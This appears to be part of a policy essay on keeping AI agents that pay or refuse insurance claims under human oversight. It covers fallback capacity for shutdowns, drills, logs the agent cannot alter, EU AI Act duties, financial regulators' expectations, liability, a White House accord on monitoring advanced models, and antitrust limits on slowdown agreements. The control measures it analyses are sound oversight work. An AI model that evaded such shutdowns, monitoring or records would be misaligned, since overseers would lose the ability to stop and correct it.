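| Policy before the shutdown | Handlers | Claims they can process by hand each day | Claims waiting after five days |
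|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting-only | 44 | 293 | 533 |
| Acting agent | 20 | 133 | 1,333 |

The 20 handlers couldn't clear that backlog even after the agent came back, because new claims would take up all their time. Demoting the agent to drafting instead of switching it off wouldn't solve the problem either, because the handlers could then process only 182 claims a day. A rule that demotes the agent after a failure would therefore be of little use to an insurer in this position.

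A shorter emergency procedure would help more than a few extra handlers. Suppose a handler confirms the policy, telephones the customer and pays an advance of up to £500 for urgent repairs, leaving the full assessment until later. If this takes 20 minutes, the 20 handlers can deal with all 400 claims on the day they arrive. The assessments would still pile up, but customers would have money for urgent repairs. The insurer has to write this procedure and decide who may authorise the advances before it needs to use it.

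The handlers also have to stay in practice. The insurer could give them one claim in twenty, chosen at random, or about one per handler per day, to process from start to finish without seeing the agent's work. This raises the average time per claim from 20 minutes to 22, so the insurer needs 22 handlers instead of 20, which costs an extra £80,000 a year, or 80p per claim. The insurer also gets a steady supply of human decisions for testing the agent and an up-to-date measure of how often its handlers make mistakes.

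Shutting an agent down in the middle of the day will also leave some claims half finished, and handlers who can't tell which ones it has paid may pay them twice. The insurer therefore needs a list of completed payments that the agent can't alter. The ServiceNow executive writing in FedScoop adds that every case an agent hands over needs a named owner and enough background for that person to act, because a case sent to a queue that nobody watches stays unresolved.

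The insurer can only find out whether all this works by running a drill. Every three months, it could switch the agent off for half a day without warning the handlers and record how long the agent took to stop, how many claims the handlers processed, how many they got wrong, and what they lacked. The first drill will probably reveal ordinary faults, such as expired passwords and a form that only the agent has filled in for a year. With 22 handlers working entirely by hand, about 127 claims would be left over, and clearing them with the agent back on would take about 42 hours of overtime. Some US banks have already begun testing backup processes for the work their agents do.

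If the handlers can't keep up even when they use the emergency procedure, the agent is handling more work than the insurer can take back, and managers should hire more people or give the agent less to do.

### Speed or spending

In the American cases, oversight capacity depended more on decisions about staff and money than on how fast the institution deployed AI. The responsible-AI division was understaffed and its council had lapsed before the order to hurry. The testing office shrank because Hegseth demanded cuts in a memo, with projected savings of $300 million a year, not because agents had overwhelmed it. The Pentagon lost about 10% of its civilian workforce in 2025, more than 78,000 people, and did not consistently analyse the effects, according to MeriTalk.

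The testing office's units also recovered at different rates. According to GAO, between June 2025 and January 2026 the space and strategic weapons unit grew from three civilian posts to nine, the cyber unit from five to nine, and the land warfare unit from four to five. All three belonged to a department trying to move quickly, but the first two recovered much faster because the office chose to rebuild them.

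Speed still matters, partly because it determines when an institution needs its overseers. An insurer that deploys on Monday needs a tester already, but if it waits a year, it has time to hire one. Deploying quickly also creates a temptation to cut the handlers who could check the agent or take over from it, because most of the money an acting agent saves comes from employing fewer of them.

At the Pentagon, the push for speed and the cuts to review staff may also share a cause, since leaders who see review as a delay are likely to want both. That could be self-defeating, because the auditors expect the staffing and coordination problems to slow the fielding of AI, according to ExecutiveGov.

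The audits cover only federal agencies in a year of exceptional job cuts, and none compares similar institutions that deployed agents at different speeds. A private insurer may behave differently. Still, the evidence suggests that neither waiting nor using agents automatically builds the capacity to oversee them.

The insurer can make spending on oversight a condition of the agent's permission to act. In the earlier example, letting the agent act instead of only drafting saves 24 handlers, or £960,000 a year. A quarter of that would pay for two handlers to cover the manual claims and four people to test the agent, read the logs, run the drills and record what went wrong, and the insurer would still save £720,000 a year. It should fill those posts before the agent makes its first payment, and withdraw that permission if too many of them stay vacant for more than, say, three months. The claims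 manager would then have as much reason as anyone to keep them filled.

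## Whether shared rules can ease the pressure to deploy

An insurer that pays for testers, drills and spare handlers has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, until something goes wrong for the rival. A rule that binds both insurers removes that disadvantage. The rule may need to be more or less strict, depending on why insurers would otherwise let agents act too soon.

In the earlier example of two competing insurers, each earned $500,000 a year more by letting its agents act than by limiting them to drafting if customers bore half of the accident losses. Making the insurers pay for all their accidents removes $400,000 of that gain. The remaining $100,000 comes from business moving between the two, and liability doesn't change it. A fine would offset it if each insurer expected to pay more than $100,000 for breaking the rule. A regulator who catches one breach in ten would therefore need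 fines above $1 million. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why liability can't simply replace regulation.

### What the EU AI Act asks of organisations that use agents

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the ordinary rules for AI systems and models cover them, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Transparency rules for AI that interacts with people or generates content have applied since 2 August 2026. The more demanding duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess who is eligible for public benefits.

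Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page calls for oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Under the rules on the Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent, trained people who have the authority to intervene. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk. These duties do not require a person to approve every action.

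Article 14 also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between developers and users. Awareness may not help much, since even the doctors trained in AI scored lower when given wrong advice in the Pakistani trial.

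An organisation can't escape these duties by limiting its agent to drafts. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that adding a person doesn't by itself make a system low-risk. If an agent recommends refusing a benefit application, the system is high-risk even though an official makes the decision. Looking up the relevant law, sorting documents into fixed folders or marking exact duplicates can be exempt. The Commission's test is therefore whether the system influences the decision, which reflects the stakes better than whether it drafts or acts. An organisation can't avoid the duties by splitting the work among several agents either, because the Commission assesses linked agents as a single system.

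In these draft guidelines, which are non-binding, the Commission places even health insurers' claims management outside the Act's high-risk list. The list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home insurance. If the insurer sold home cover in Ireland, it could let an agent refuse burst-pipe claims without taking on any of the high-risk duties. It should still record why it thinks those duties don't apply. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many companies have opinions about their classification but no approved document to defend them.

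EU data protection law fills part of this gap by giving people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The right has exceptions, including for some decisions needed to perform a contract, but the person can then demand human review. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same logic, refusals may still count as automated decisions when a handler approves four hundred of them a day with little scrutiny.

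### The postponement, and who benefits from it

The high-risk duties haven't changed behaviour much, because most don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them for listed uses such as benefits decisions from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as some medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and that keeping the old date would have raised costs unjustifiably.

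That is a reasonable excuse, but the same regulation also gives suppliers a reason to hurry. If a supplier lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A product launched just before the deadline therefore has an advantage over one held back for two more months of testing. The advantage may not last long for agents, because their suppliers replace the underlying models every few months, but that depends on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

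A benefits office could also take on unexpected duties if it buys a general office agent and uses it to assess applications. The European Commission warns that changing a system's purpose in this way can make the buyer responsible for the developer's duties as well as its own.

### What financial and health regulators expect

Financial supervisors can move faster than legislators because they already license the firms they supervise. In late 2025, Australia's financial regulator, APRA, examined AI at selected large banks, insurers and pension funds. By 30 April 2026 it had written to every firm it regulates. APRA (2026) warned that governance wasn't keeping pace with adoption, but also that failing to embrace AI may put businesses "at a strategic disadvantage". The second warning adds to the pressure on cautious firms to deploy, which APRA's rules could relieve.

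Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA calls for a step change in AI related risk management* (2026) reports that APRA's minimum expectations include an inventory of AI uses, named owners, staff training and human involvement in high-risk decisions. Clayton Utz's *APRA's AI letter* adds that firms need security controls over "agentic and autonomous workflows". APRA found that access management systems hadn't adjusted to non-human users, according to Thomsons' *From awareness to action*. Internal audit teams lacked the skills to assess agents and relied on occasional samples, according to IDM's *APRA Threatens Action Over AI Governance Failures*. Without auditors who know how to test an agent, an insurer can't show APRA that the agent is safe.

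Singapore's central bank, MAS, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that explicitly cover agents at all financial institutions. Firms have until 7 October 2027 to meet the requirements on oversight and risk management, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS has also worked with the industry on SAFR, a possible method for controlling agents while they run. It sets out how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when a person gets involved and what the firm records. Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* reports that firms have tried SAFR on payments, with agents executing routine transactions within preset limits. This applies the idea behind Singapore's general framework for agents to a supervised industry.

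The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, has so far mostly explained how existing law applies. Its 2025 opinion covers record-keeping, fairness and human oversight. According to Funds Europe, the opinion adds no new legal requirements and excludes systems that are high-risk under the AI Act. The claims mailbox isn't high-risk, so the opinion is more relevant to it than Article 14.

EIOPA (2026) also surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds used generative AI, but most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Internal tools, such as those for extracting invoice data or writing emails, made up 64% of the uses. Insurers expected autonomous agents to become more important later. So in early 2026, most European insurers probably had few rivals whose agents paid claims, although Allianz was already processing nearly half of its German pet claims automatically. Respondents named compliance,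 data security and a shortage of skilled staff among the main obstacles to adoption. Existing rules may therefore be slowing all insurers down, but the survey doesn't show how much of the delay is due to each obstacle.

Health regulation gives suppliers a clearer reason to stop at drafts. In Britain, a transcription tool that does more than draft can count as a medical device, which means extra regulatory work. The same rule applies to every supplier. But classification depends on what the software is for, so a company can't exempt a diagnostic tool by calling its diagnosis a draft.

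### Who pays when an agent errs

Courts have so far tended to hold organisations responsible for what their software does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812 to a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

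In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine, which ran the exchange, reversed the trades. Singapore's highest court held that the reversal broke Quoine's contract with B2C2, the trader that had profited. The programs followed fixed rules, and the court looked at what their programmer had known and intended, so it is less clear how it would treat an AI agent. Still, an insurer may be unable to cancel an absurd settlement that its agent has agreed to.

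An organisation that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to limit the agent even if its rivals don't. That incentive is weak when each loss is small. Few customers will sue over an underpayment of £300, and a company won't hire testers to avoid an occasional award of C$812. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, make it easier to claim against developers for injury or damaged property. They don't cover purely financial losses, so they wouldn't help a customer whose claim an agent wrongly refused.

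Insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentive to be careful. A company with full cover bears little of the cost of an accident unless its premium reflects how carefully it uses AI. Some insurers have instead moved to exclude AI from their cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional cover. Without insurance, a company with a lot to lose will be more careful, but a start-up that would go bankrupt after one bad accident may not be, because it can't pay more than it owns.

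Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. To buy such cover, a company needs a measured error rate as a baseline. If these policies became common, an insurer could ask for a quote to find out how much another £500 of payment authority would cost. It is still unclear whether the exclusions or the new policies have made companies deploy agents more carefully.

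### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four commitments. Each company is to monitor its most advanced models and stop them from accessing outside systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check these controls, an outside auditor or evaluator is to check them again, and an independent board committee is to oversee the arrangement.

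The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Companies that break it risk embarrassment and perhaps stricter laws. It doesn't set up a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could look for a lenient auditor. Microsoft's chief executive and two Palantir executives attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft sells Copilot and Palantir supplies Maven, so the accord doesn't cover two companies whose AI is already used in offices and in war.

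In early December, the government's AI task force met the six companies and gave them until 31 December to have internal safety teams and outside auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The auditors will therefore start work before they have an agreed standard to audit against. They can spend January learning how each company's systems work, but nobody can judge the accord's effect until the auditors have reported something a company would have preferred to keep quiet.

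Even a successful accord might not reduce the pressure on insurers to deploy agents. The six companies agreed on how to build and test models, but the accord doesn't limit what their customers' agents may do. If it makes models safer, accidents will cost insurers less, and letting agents act will become more attractive. Even if developers also agreed to build new models more slowly, insurers would still compete using the models they already had. To reduce that pressure, insurers would need a shared limit of their own, such as a rule that only a person may refuse a claim.

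### When an agreement to be careful may be illegal

Competition law makes such agreements risky because it generally forbids rivals to agree to compete less. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscribers' plans worth less. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged agreement took shape largely on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

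*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement describes the dilemma the two insurers face, and the plaintiffs treat it as evidence of a conspiracy. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. But a company in that dilemma loses business if it slows down alone, so the plaintiffs would mainly allow the kind of caution that costs a company the most.

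The plaintiffs may not win. American courts usually require more than similar behaviour by rivals to prove collusion, and public support for an idea isn't necessarily a promise to carry it out. Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and asked the government to mediate or to grant a narrow waiver for safety discussions. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption. Under the accord, signed eleven days after the lawsuit was filed, the six companies meet regularly to set standards. The president's signature probably doesn't protect those meetings. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave oil companies no immunity for propping up petrol prices.

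Regulators could issue guidance on which discussions they won't challenge, such as exchanging details of new attacks, instead of granting a formal exemption. Guidance also gives companies less cover for fixing prices in the name of safety. But it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, such as the customers who brought this lawsuit.

Insurers would face the same problem. If they agreed not to let agents pay claims, a customer could complain that they had conspired to provide slower service. Sharing test methods and reports of attacks is easier to defend, because each insurer still decides what its agent may do. The safest course is to ask a regulator for a rule. The plaintiffs in the AI case don't oppose companies asking Congress or the White House to regulate them, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

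### Slow rules, small firms and foreign rivals

The Omnibus supports the complaint that rules arrive too late, because it delayed the duties for listed uses by 16 months. If the length of task an agent can complete doubles every seven months, it grows nearly fivefold in that time. A law written around today's products would be out of date before it applied. But a duty to keep logs, or to be able to stop an agent safely, should stay useful much longer than a list of approved techniques. APRA's example also suggests that a supervisor can go from studying firms to instructing them in about half a year.

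Rules can favour large firms because much of the cost of oversight is fixed. Suppose any insurer whose agent makes payments needs four people to test it, read its logs and run drills, at a total cost of £160,000 a year. That comes to £1.60 per claim for an insurer with 100,000 claims a year and £16 for one with 10,000. In the earlier example, letting the agent act saved £9.60 per claim compared with drafts alone. The small insurer would therefore lose money by letting its agent act, while competing with a large insurer that profits from doing so.

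Regulators can reduce this cost by letting small insurers share a testing team. MAS wants firms to apply its guidelines proportionately, and the EU has softened its requirement that companies train staff, partly because of the burden on small companies. Exempting small firms from the tests would be a mistake, since a wrongly refused claim hurts a customer just as much when the insurer is small. A small insurer that can't share the cost should use AI agents only for drafting.

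The objection about foreign rivals is much stronger for armies than for insurers. Neither the EU nor the White House can make China's armed forces wait, and the accord doesn't bind Chinese AI companies. But a foreign insurer usually needs local permission to sell home insurance, so the local supervisor can apply the same rule to it. The AI Act also applies to companies outside the EU that place AI on its market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Software companies are in between, because a foreign competitor can use unrestricted agents to write a product and sell only the product in Europe.

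### Rules for drafting and rules for wider permissions

A drafting-only rule works best as binding law or a condition of a licence. An inspector can check compliance without understanding the model, by looking at which tools the agent can use and asking it to send a test payment. Rivals can also easily see that everyone has to obey the rule, which matters if each insurer is holding back only because it believes the others are. But such a rule doesn't loosen as agents improve, so legislators who adopt one should give it an expiry date, so that somebody has to make the case for renewing it.

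Graduated autonomy needs a supervisor who can judge evidence and return every few months, so APRA and MAS are better placed to enforce it than a legislature. Article 14 also fits this approach because it ties oversight to the level of autonomy. Liability and insurance can support it by making firms pay roughly what the errors from each new permission cost, provided customers can recover small losses. The main risk is that the supervisor will be as short of skilled people as the firms it inspects and will end up approving documents without judging the evidence.

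A supervisor could combine the two by requiring a person to decide every refusal while letting insurers earn wider permissions for their agents to make payments. Insurers would still compete on how quickly they pay valid claims, but none could gain an advantage by having an agent turn customers down.
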